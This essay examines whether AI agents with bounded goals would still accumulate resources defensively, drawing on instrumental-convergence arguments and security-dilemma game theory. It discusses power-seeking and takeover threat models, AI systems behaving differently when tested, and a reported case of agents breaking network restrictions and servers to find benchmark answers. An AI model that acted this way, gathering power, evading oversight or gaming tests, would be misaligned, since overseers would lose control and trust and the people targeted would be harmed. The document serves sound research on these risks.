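# Defensive resource accumulation and security dilemmas among AI agents with bounded goals

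## Why would an agent with a modest goal want more than it needs?

Defensive accumulation means gathering resources to protect what one already has. A household does this when it buys a second lock, and a state does it when it raises an army that it hopes never to use. Writers on AI safety took an interest in the idea because it suggests that giving a very capable AI system a small goal may be less reassuring than it looks. Even if the system could finish its task in a few days, it might go on collecting energy, computers and land in case somebody undid its work. Two such systems living side by side might also alarm each other. Scholars of international relations call this problem among states the security dilemma, in which the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe.

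### Goals, ceilings and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions for their likely results, such as a person, a company, a state, or a piece of software. Saying that a program "wants" something means only that it chooses actions likely to lead to that thing, whether or not it has feelings.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare agents to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Fuel is the instrumental goal, and a stranger can predict the stop without knowing where the driver is headed.

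A bounded goal is a final goal that an agent can fully achieve with modest resources. Keeping one car red is bounded, because a few cans of paint are enough and a second red car adds no value. Making as many paperclips as possible is unbounded for practical purposes, since the agent can always make more with another ton of steel.

Agents rarely know for sure what their actions will bring about, so theorists usually assume that an agent maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number that stands for how much the agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an action *a*, multiply the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

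EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

For the car, let *u* be 1 if it stays red and 0 if it does not. The sum then reduces to the probability that the car stays red. Although *u* cannot exceed 1, the agent maximizes the probability that *u* is 1, and there is nearly always some way to raise that probability slightly.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a reason to expect real AI systems to behave like this. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and others can exploit its confusion. A system that can rewrite itself therefore has an incentive to remove such circular preferences, and Omohundro thought this would end in expected-utility maximization. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also models agents as expected-utility maximizers,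 but is skeptical of arguments like Omohundro's and calls the assumption substantive. The case for defensive accumulation relies on the same assumption, so it is open to the same doubt.

### The red car

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an AI that cares only that one particular car be red. Even after the AI has painted the car, the sun could fade the paint, a truck could hit the car, or someone who prefers blue could repaint it. Each of these has some probability, so the chance that the car stays red is below 1.

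The agent can raise the chance that the car is red by building a garage and a fence, installing cameras, storing spare paint, and keeping a second copy of itself in another city in case the first breaks down. All of this takes material and energy, so an agent that maximizes the probability of a red car has a reason to acquire both, even though the car can be red today without them. That reason can become tiny as the probability approaches 1, and other considerations can outweigh it, but it does not vanish on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI could probably always find some way to use extra energy to build defenses and become more certain of the outcome.

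They also offer a possible counterexample. A scuba diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people on land do not keep ever-growing stockpiles of oxygen canisters. This is consistent with the argument, because almost nothing threatens the air supply of someone on land, so a canister would add almost no safety. But the example does show how much the argument depends on there being a threat.

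In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) described "drives" that advanced AI systems of any design would have, meaning tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". These included self-protection and acquiring resources. The standard illustration is a robot that values winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that plans ahead will try to stay plugged in, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that protection would involve hardening the machine physically, storing data redundantly, guarding against intrusion and deception, and scattering copies so that no single accident destroys them all. The same robot would want computing power for its search algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors.

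The chess robot, however, wants to win as many games as it can, so it is not a modest agent. Most of its desire for money and computers comes from that goal. If its goal were to win one game, books and tutors would be useless to it after the win, and so would guards, because nobody can undo a past victory. A bounded goal leads to defensive accumulation only if the result has to be maintained, as with keeping a car red.

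When a goal has to last, limiting it changes how an agent uses extra resources but does not by itself stop the agent from using more. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system shifts resources among its parts until an extra unit would add the same amount to expected utility wherever the system put it. For example, if an agent's goal is to keep a car painted, more paint adds nothing once the car has a good coat, so the agent puts the next unit of resources into a fence to protect the car.

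### When the next unit is worth having

Write *r* for the resources the agent devotes to protection, *p*(*r*) for the probability that its achievement survives, *V* for the value it places on the achievement, and *C*(*r*) for what the resources cost it. The agent chooses *r* to make *p*(*r*)*V* − *C*(*r*) as large as possible. If each unit of protection helps less than the one before and units do not get cheaper, it keeps acquiring as long as

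*p*′(*r*) · *V* > *C*′(*r*)

or in words, as long as the survival probability that the next unit adds, times the value of the goal, exceeds the cost of that unit.

Suppose there is a 10% risk that someone repaints the car, each unit of defense halves the remaining risk, and *V* is 1. The first unit adds 5 percentage points of safety, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth 0.625. If every unit costs 0.01, equivalent to one percentage point, the agent buys three and stops. At a hundredth of that price, it buys nine. If the price instead starts at 0.01 and halves with every purchase, each unit is worth five times what it costs, and the agent never stops, however small the gains become. Diminishing returns therefore don't guarantee a stopping point. Whether the agent stops depends on how quickly costs fall compared with benefits.

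A person who fortifies a garage may have to give up holidays, but an agent that cares only about the car gives up nothing else it values. Acquiring a resource can harm its goal only by making the car less safe, for example by using energy needed for the fence or by provoking a neighbor. The benefit and the harm are then both changes in the car's survival probability multiplied by *V*, the value the agent places on its survival, so *V* cancels when the two are compared. A goal that seems trivial to us can therefore justify as much accumulation as a grand one, provided the agent has no other concerns to weigh against it.

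In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considered a superintelligence (an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) that ultimately cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, perhaps its home planet. It would still have instrumental reasons to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers that work out better uses of the small region, or "ever-more robust defenses" around it. Gathering them would take little effort with von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. One successful launch could eventually bring in a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there. Because each further gain would take less and less effort, Bostrom thought the expansion might well go on indefinitely, even under steeply declining returns.

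Bostrom argued that an impatient agent could still want resources that arrive a hundred million years from now. Impatience shrinks the present value of what a distant probe brings in, but it also shrinks the present value of the resources used to launch it by the same factor, give or take a constant, so the comparison between the two stays much the same.

Bostrom also described a machine told to make 32 paperclips, which might test them forever to be sure it had succeeded. This case is easy to confuse with the red car, but the machine is unsure whether it reached its goal at all, whereas a defensive accumulator is unsure only whether its success will last.

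### Where the argument gets weaker

The cosmic version of the argument fits what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival, though later retellings tend to drop this limit. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that would have to use a lot of resources to achieve it, and Bostrom allowed that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. For example, a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom wrote that when a superintelligence is unsure whether it has equals, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. The argument is therefore most complete for an agent with nobody to fear, except perhaps distant aliens, and becomes uncertain when there are rivals, which is when defense would matter most.

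The formal work has a related gap. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent scores points for every bit set to 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit in any region, which permanently ruins the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. They prove that an agent with no interest in some region will burn all of that region's bits, or all but one, to get energy for improvements elsewhere.

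But the proof assumes that enough zeros remain elsewhere. If the regions the agent cares about already consist entirely of ones, the Bit Universe's equivalent of a car that is already red, the agent has no use for energy. Bits in this world don't decay and nobody flips them back, so the agent has no defensive motive either. It would also lose nothing by burning its neighbor's region, so its lack of a defensive motive does little to protect the neighbor. The model can produce defensive accumulation only if a threat is added to it.

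There is decent support for the idea that easily satisfied agents lean toward protection when threatened. Tarsney compares two kinds of power in a world with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first power, which guarantees success, while the second would give it an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that likes only one of the ten prefers the second power, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please", and the red-car agent is a clear example because it accepts nearly any future in which nobody paints the car blue.

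A bounded goal can also discourage an agent from seeking power. Tarsney finds that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers, but makes an exception for those whose prospects are already very good without it. If an agent that only wants to keep a car from turning blue already has a 99.9% chance of success, more power can add at most 0.1 percentage points. A grab for power with a 1% chance of ending in the agent's defeat and a blue car would be a bad bet. So a bounded goal seems to favor safe precautions that take few resources over bold ones, at least while the agent feels fairly secure.

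Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this style of inference. The fact that resources would help an agent reach its goal does not show that the agent will pursue them, let alone how far it will go to get them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. In the inequality above, the usefulness of resources affects only the left-hand side, while everything else the agent cares about enters on the right.

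Yudkowsky and Soares draw almost the opposite lesson from the fact that agents have many goals. They argue that the more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied, and one such goal is enough to make the AI keep wanting more. Both points can be true, because a concern for not harming the neighbors gives an agent a reason to leave their land alone, while a desire for ever-larger computers gives it a reason to take the land. Which goals an agent has therefore matters more than how many it has. The red car example avoids this dispute by assuming an agent with a single concern, which makes the example simple but unrepresentative of most agents.

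### What the argument takes for granted

Three premises carry the argument from a finished car to a growing stockpile.

- **Rivals may exist**, now or later. Without them the agent still has rust and accidents to worry about, but those rarely call for an army. Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why a superintelligence would want no rivals: it might have to share the universe's resources with them, and they might destroy it. For an agent with a bounded goal the first reason mostly falls away. The second stays.
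- **Resources buy safety.** In symbols, *p*′(*r*) is above zero by enough to matter. If attack is so cheap that a fortune spent on walls barely helps, the agent has little reason to build them.
- **Acquisition does not itself create enemies.** The inequality treats the danger as fixed, like the weather. A rival is not like the weather, because it can respond.

To see what a response does, let *R* stand for the rival's resources, so that the agent's safety becomes *p*(*r*, *R*). The full effect of one more unit is then

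d*p*/d*r* = ∂*p*/∂*r* + (∂*p*/∂*R*) · (d*R*/d*r*)

An extra unit of resources benefits an agent directly, but it also causes harm if a rival sees it and arms in reply. When the harm outweighs the benefit, accumulating makes the agent less safe, and an agent that foresaw this would hold back. Gaining power need not set agents against each other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could dictate the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

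### Two games and an equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard tools for analyzing this problem. One is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices (one per player) in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The outcome may be one that no player likes.

Suppose two agents each decide whether to arm or hold back. The numbers below rank the results for one of them, with 4 the best. The other agent's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

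| Own choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Arm | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Arm | Arm | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back | Arm | 1 | 1 |

When two rivals deciding whether to arm face a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to arm, even though both would prefer that neither did.

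The assurance game, or stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each could catch a hare alone. Both agents do best when both hold back, and each arms only for fear that the other will. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on trust. If the numbers in the table are utilities and *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected utility of 1 + 3*q* and arming has 2 + *q*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *q* is above one half. An agent that only wants its own car to stay red has no use for a defenseless rival's territory as such, so it seems at first to belong in the right-hand column.

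## How can agents that want only safety come to threaten one another?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the competition to build superintelligence, argues that a treaty in an assurance game would not strictly need enforcement, because neither side gains by cheating a partner that complies. The hard part is being sure that the other side will comply. An agent that wants nothing from its neighbor still has to judge whether the neighbor wants something from it, and what the neighbor suspects of it.

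A security seeker would leave other agents alone if it were sure that they would leave it alone, whereas a greedy agent would take their resources even if it were perfectly safe. The agent with the red car is a security seeker, and the question is how two such agents could come into conflict.

### The dilemma and the spiral

The political scientist John Herz argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that groups living side by side with no higher authority over them cannot count on anyone else for protection. Each therefore gathers power against the rest, which gives the rest more to fear. Herz thought human societies had struggled with this throughout history, and he saw the nuclear standoff as an extreme case. A year later, the historian Herbert Butterfield added that each side feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the other's. Because each side knows its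 own intentions are harmless, it sees no innocent reason for the other to arm.

Not every precaution threatens others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain, however, needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet that could do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a large navy before the First World War, British ministers objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis calls their position half correct because the German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to their own fleet.

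Defensive accumulation can also create a need for more accumulation. States seize land or supplies outside their borders to protect what they have, and then need to protect the new possessions. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that each time the defense of India came up for discussion, about every five years, the "gateways" that Britain had to guard had moved further away from India. Planners can also easily overlook the option of mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903 recommended building a railway near the Persian border after considering three scenarios, in which only Britain, only Russia, or both built one. It left out the possibility that neither would build.

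In what Jervis called the spiral model, one side's defensive step alarms the other, whose response alarms the first. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of that model. Jervis partly blamed misunderstanding, since leaders who understood the dilemma might find a way around it. Very capable AI systems might understand it perfectly well, so an important question is whether they would still fall into it.

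### Fear of the other's fear

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1960 chapter by the economist Thomas Schelling (Schelling, 1980), describes an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. A small fear on each side seems bound to grow with each layer of this reasoning.

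Schelling tried to build a model in which two sides' guesses about each other's fear make an attack more likely, and at first failed. In one example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both sides know this. If both choose peace, the expected value for each is 0.64. Attacking a side that has chosen peace is worth only 0.4, so both hold back, and each knows that the other will. They hold back as long as neither side's chance of an irrational attack exceeds 50%. If either side's chance is higher than that, both attack at once. Fear either has no effect on their choices or determines them completely, and the layers of mutual guessing add nothing.

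Schelling described two ways fear can build up gradually. The first is nervousness. If fright makes the householder's trigger finger less steady, and the burglar can see that, each makes the other more nervous. The second can happen even when both sides reason well. If each side relies on a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber, a side that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly accept weaker evidence before it fires. It will then act on more false alarms, which makes it more dangerous to its rival. The rival then has reason to accept weaker evidence too, and both sides end up less safe.

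### How a small suspicion can spread

Schelling's two players know each other's odds, but fear spreads much further when agents differ in how easily they become afraid and cannot tell how nervous their rivals are.

Suppose, for illustration, that everyone believes 10% of agents are greedy and will attack regardless. Each security seeker attacks once its estimate of the chance that its rival will attack passes a personal threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, a fifth of the security seekers have a threshold below 0.1, so the greedy 10% are enough to make them attack. These security seekers make up 18% of all agents, so the expected share of attackers rises to 28%. That pushes more security seekers past their thresholds, and so on.

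| Step of reasoning | Thresholds from 0 to 0.5 | Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 10% |

These steps need not take any time, because agents that have never met can reason through all of them before any of them acts. If the lowest threshold is 0.2, however, a 10% risk is below every agent's threshold and the process never begins.

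The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give the formal version. Attacking costs an agent *c*, an amount that only the agent itself knows. Attacking a rival that holds back brings a gain *µ*, and holding back against a rival that attacks brings a loss *d*, which is larger than *µ*. An agent that puts the chance of an attack at *p* will attack if

*c* < *µ* + *p*(*d* − *µ*)

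so its threshold is (*c* − *µ*)/(*d* − *µ*). Agents with *c* below *µ* are greedy, since they attack even when *p* is zero. With *µ* = 1, *d* = 19 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, this is exactly the first column of the table. Baliga and Sjöström show that if costs are spread evenly and nobody's cost exceeds *d*, the only equilibrium is for every agent to attack.

The result holds even when greedy agents are very rare. In the first column, replacing 10% with one agent in a thousand only lengthens the climb from four steps to ten, because the share at least doubles at each step until it reaches 100%. The result depends on whether there is always a slightly more nervous agent to frighten the next one. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) states this as a "multiplier condition", which requires that *F*(*c*) · *d* ≥ *c* at every cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share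 of agents whose cost of attacking is below *c*. The condition fails when agents with low costs are scarce. If it fails and *µ* is small enough, a more peaceful equilibrium exists alongside the one in which every agent arms.

The second column has two equilibria. If a rumor raised everyone's estimate to 30%, the next estimates would be 25%, 17.5% and then 10% again. If it raised the estimate to 45%, which is above the tipping point of 40%, estimates would climb until everyone attacked. Calm among these agents can therefore survive a small scare, but a big enough one could end it permanently, even if the scare were baseless.

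Some agents can limit how far fear spreads, because an agent never attacks out of fear if attacking costs it more than suffering an attack would. If *µ* stays at 1 and *d* at 19 but costs are spread from 0 to 30, over a third of agents are like this. One agent in thirty is greedy, and in equilibrium one in twelve attacks, so fear still more than doubles the share of agents that attack.

The loss *d* has a large effect on an agent's threshold. The more the agent stands to lose by waiting, the lower its threshold, which fits Jervis's view that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the continent with some detachment because, as an island, it would have time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria had strong neighbors on all sides and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right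 to interfere in other states' affairs. An AI system that a rival could delete in a single action would be in Austria's position.

### When arms build up by degrees

Agents can also frighten one another by arming a little at a time. In the 1930s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described such arms races with a pair of equations, where *x* and *y* are the two sides' stocks of arms:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

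d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a side arm even against an unarmed rival. The race settles down if

*ab* > *kl*

To see why, suppose *y* rises by one unit. Then *x* settles *k*/*a* higher, which makes *y* settle (*k*/*a*)(*l*/*b*) higher. If this second rise in *y* is smaller than the first, each round is weaker than the last and the race dies down. Schelling's warning-system model has a similar condition, that the two sides' responses to each other must multiply to less than 1.

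If restraint is *a* = *b* = 2, reaction is *k* = *l* = 1, and *g* = *h* = 10, both sides settle at 10 units of arms, twice what each would hold if it ignored the other. If restraint is 1 and reaction is 2, both sides' arms grow without limit. Starting from nothing, each side has about 17 units after one period, 64 after two and 191 after three.

Richardson's two sides react mechanically, as if neither could foresee the other's response, so his equations describe habits better than strategy. They still give a reason to worry about single-minded agents. An agent shows restraint largely because it wants its resources for other things. One that cares only about a red car has few other uses for them, so its restraint term may be small.

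### If nobody is greedy, what is there to fear?

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that the security dilemma explains less than its supporters think. If all states wanted only safety, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. So arms races and wars must happen partly because some states want more than safety. Andrew Kydd made a similar argument in 1997 and added that security seekers can usually find ways to recognize one another.

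The objection is correct if the greedy share in the table is zero, because then nobody has a reason to attack. But peace depends on the share being exactly zero and on everyone knowing it. The 10% in the example is a belief, so even if every agent were in fact a security seeker, they would all attack if they all held that belief and their thresholds were spread from 0 to 0.5. Hobbes made much the same argument in the seventeenth century. In the passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote, he argues that because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, others who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" cannot survive by only defending themselves.

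Kydd's model, as Baliga and Sjöström summarize it, differs from theirs in having only two kinds of state, greedy ones and security seekers. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm, because there is no range of increasingly nervous states through which fear could spread. Whether suspicion spreads among real agents therefore depends on how varied they are, which is an empirical question and hard to settle in advance.

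Even an agent that knew its neighbor's present intentions perfectly could still fear that they would change. Jervis pointed out that even a government fully committed to the present order cannot bind its successors, since leaders change their minds and new leaders come to power. For an agent whose achievement has to last, even small annual risks add up. If a peaceful neighbor had a 1% chance each year of turning greedy, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century.

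### Proving that one is harmless

Kydd's answer to uncertainty about motives is the costly signal, an action that is worthwhile for a security seeker but not for a greedy agent. Suppose either kind of agent would lose protection worth 2 by scrapping some weapons, and a greedy agent would also lose planned conquests worth 5. If the trust gained is worth 4, scrapping the weapons leaves a security seeker 2 better off and a greedy agent 3 worse off. Only security seekers will scrap them, so observers can believe the signal.

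Trust may be worth more to a greedy agent than to one that wants only safety, because an unsuspecting neighbor is an easy victim. If it were worth enough, the greedy agent would scrap its weapons too, and disarming would not prove that an agent is peaceful. A good signal therefore has to reduce the sender's ability to exploit the trust it earns. Signing a treaty does not do that by itself. In 1935 Hitler accepted a naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, which Baliga and Sjöström cite as an example of an insincere dove. Giving up weapons is more convincing, but it is most dangerous for the agents that are easiest to destroy, which also have the most need to reassure others and be reassured.

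Communication can sometimes help. In the 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström let the two players announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before they choose. They find an equilibrium in which the most peaceful and the greediest agents say "Dove", while fairly nervous agents in between say "Hawk". If both say "Hawk", neither arms, since neither is greedy. If only one says "Hawk", both arm. If both say "Dove", each knows that its rival is not one of the nervous agents. This stops fear from spreading, so the peaceful agents are willing to risk not arming. If greedy agents are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certain to almost zero. The result relies on both sides understanding an odd convention in the same way.

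### Copies, changeable goals and hidden motives

Some features of AI systems would make their motives easier to judge, others would make them harder to judge, and copying does both. Two copies of the same program with the same instructions have unusually good evidence about each other, because each can consult its own goals. They can still come into conflict, for example if each wants *its own* car to be red and there is only one can of paint. For an outsider, copying raises the stakes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people. Unlike a thousand human neighbors, who differ in character, a thousand copies may all turn out to be greedy.

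Jervis's problem of future motives is worse for agents whose goals can be edited. A government changes course over years, but a developer, an intruder or the AI system itself might rewrite the system's goals overnight. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an AI system successfully given the intended aims may not keep them, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that have other aims. Editable goals could also help, because an agent able to alter its own goals might deliberately make itself harmless, which no government can do. A rival would still need a way to confirm that the change was real and permanent.

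The motives of current AI systems are also hard to read. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its behavior, which reveals little about why the system behaves that way. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals could produce the same behavior, and that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result. In Kydd's terms, this makes a clean test record a weaker signal, because a greedy system gives up very little by behaving well while observed.

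Better ways to inspect AI systems, such as reading a rival's source code, could change this, and they might not have to work on every agent. Baliga and Sjöström found that fear need not spread if just *one* side's type is common knowledge. In the first column of the table, suppose everybody can see that one agent is a security seeker with a threshold above 10%. It has no reason to attack a stranger who has a 10% chance of being greedy. The stranger can see this, so it has no reason to attack either unless it is greedy. Even though nobody has learned anything about the stranger, the chance that it attacks can then fall from 100% to 10%.

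## When do defensive resources look like preparations for attack?

An agent that cannot observe another agent's goals may still be able to see what that agent owns. A wall around a garage alarms almost nobody, but a thousand armed drones are alarming whatever their owner intends. Most of what an AI system would gather is between these extremes, because computers, electricity and money can be used for nearly any purpose.

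Jervis argued that two things largely determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offense-defense balance, which is how much an agent must spend on defense to offset a given amount that a rival spends on attack. The other is distinguishability, which is whether an observer can tell means of defense from means of attack.

### Jervis's four worlds

Suppose 50 cents of defense cancels a dollar of attack. If one side adds a dollar of arms, its rival can restore its own safety with 50 cents. The first side then needs only 25 cents to respond, and the responses keep shrinking toward zero. If it instead takes two dollars of defense to cancel a dollar of attack, each response is twice as large as the one before, and spending keeps growing.

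Jervis separated this question of cost from whether it is better to strike first with the forces one already has. In 1914 European governments believed that whichever army moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage, so their armies rushed forward. They did not believe this about navies, because submarines, mines and coastal guns protected a fleet in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself.

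Distinguishability helps in a different way. If defensive arms look defensive, security seekers can recognize one another, and they get some warning when a neighbor starts building means of attack. They can also agree to ban those means without leaving anybody exposed. Combining the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell defense from attack** | Security seekers buy the same arms as aggressors and are tempted to strike first. This is the most dangerous world. | Arming still alarms others, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. |
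| **Observers can tell defense from attack** | Security seekers can show what they are, but aggression may still pay, so everyone has to keep watch. | Security seekers have no reason to buy means of attack, and aggressors give themselves away. This is the safest world. |

Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the case where defense has the advantage but is hard to distinguish from offense. Europe's leaders before 1914 believed that offense had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favor defense overwhelmingly.

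### What an AI's holdings look like from outside

What an agent owns largely determines which row it is in, and technology determines the column. Sorting the things an AI system might plausibly collect gives something like this:

| Holding | Use in protection | Use in attack | Can a rival tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patches | Close flaws in the agent's own software | Almost none | Usually |
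| Hardened storage | Keeps data and spare parts safe | Helps an attacker survive retaliation | Usually |
| Copies of itself | Replace a copy that fails | Plan attacks or operate weapons | Perhaps, if the copies are switched off |
| Factories | Make fences and spare parts | Make weapons | Only by watching what comes out |
| Energy | Powers sensors and repairs | Powers weapons and factories | Hardly |
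| Computing power | Finds the agent's own weak points | Finds a rival's weak points | Hardly |
| Money | Buys any of the above | Buys any of the above | No |

Computing power, at the bottom of the table, is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A tank has a recognizable shape and takes time to build, but a data center used to scan for intruders looks the same from the outside as one used to plan an invasion. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at", but an observer cannot see where computing power is aimed. A data center can also switch from one use to the other without any change in hardware, so even a correct judgment about its use today is weak evidence about its use tomorrow.

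Skills can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a language model released to selected organizations in April 2026, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train it for that purpose, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Agents with such skills can do harm even when their task is modest. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk et al., 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards got around network restrictions and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a benchmark.

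Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference settled on immobility as the sign that a weapon is defensive. Arms that cannot move under their own power, or can move only after a long delay, are good only for defending a state's own territory. Short range is a weaker sign of defense, and dependence on surprise usually points to attack. Russia built its railroads to a wider gauge than its neighbors did, which made it harder to supply an invasion into or out of Russia.

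An AI system could copy most of these ideas. It could keep its computers at one fixed site with no outgoing connections, build a power plant just large enough for that site, and store its spare copies switched off in a vault that neighbors may visit. It could patch its own software but refuse to study anyone else's. Each of these limits would hamper a greedy agent more than a security seeker, so each could serve as a costly signal in Kydd's sense. An agent that guards a single car would give up less than most by accepting them, because it never needs to act far from the garage.

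A security seeker may still want the means to attack. If attack takes far fewer resources than defense, the agent may not have enough for a purely defensive force. The agent may also need to retake something it has lost, or to threaten a rival's possessions because the rival will not stop fighting otherwise. Aggressors also build defenses. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would begin to see their foreign policies very differently once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in. The fortifications freed the German army for use elsewhere.

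Between nuclear rivals, a defense can be more threatening than a weapon. Each side is safe because it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing the other's best first attack. A missile shield over one side's cities threatens the other side's safety because it would let the shielded side attack without fear of retaliation. Missiles on submarines are much less threatening, provided they are too inaccurate to destroy the other side's weapons and are useful mainly for retaliation. Hardened storage for an AI could alarm its neighbors for the same reason as a missile shield does, if their safety depended on being able to retaliate.

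*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) summarizes a dispute over whether a state's choice of forces can reveal its intentions. Defensive realists think it can, whereas offensive realists think it cannot because aggressors have reasons to hide their intentions. The offensive realists' case seems stronger for computing power than for forts, since an aggressor can hide its intentions behind general-purpose equipment without giving anything up.

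### Measuring the balance

In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed defining the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to seize territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1. A high ratio favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, invert the ratio, so a higher number means an easier attack.

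The ratio is simple to define, but people have been bad at estimating it before a war. Most leaders in 1914 expected a short war that the attacker would win. That war favored defenders instead, so Britain and France expected defense to dominate again in 1939, but German tanks broke through the following spring. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap antitank missiles had restored the advantage of defense, but closer study left them unsure. Jervis conceded that there is no simple way to determine whether offense or defense has the advantage.

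Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, raised a more basic objection. Lieber examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons, and found that technology could occasionally favor offense or defense, but that leaders' beliefs about the balance had little effect on the likelihood of war. If Lieber is right, Jervis's four worlds explain less about why wars start than Jervis thought, even if they describe the incentives correctly.

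*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance, and a formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* shows one reason they might not. In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be small and quick. The states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need heavy arms to deter each other and then fight large wars if deterrence fails. Making attack easier could therefore mean more wars but fewer deaths in each.

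### How the balance changes with scale

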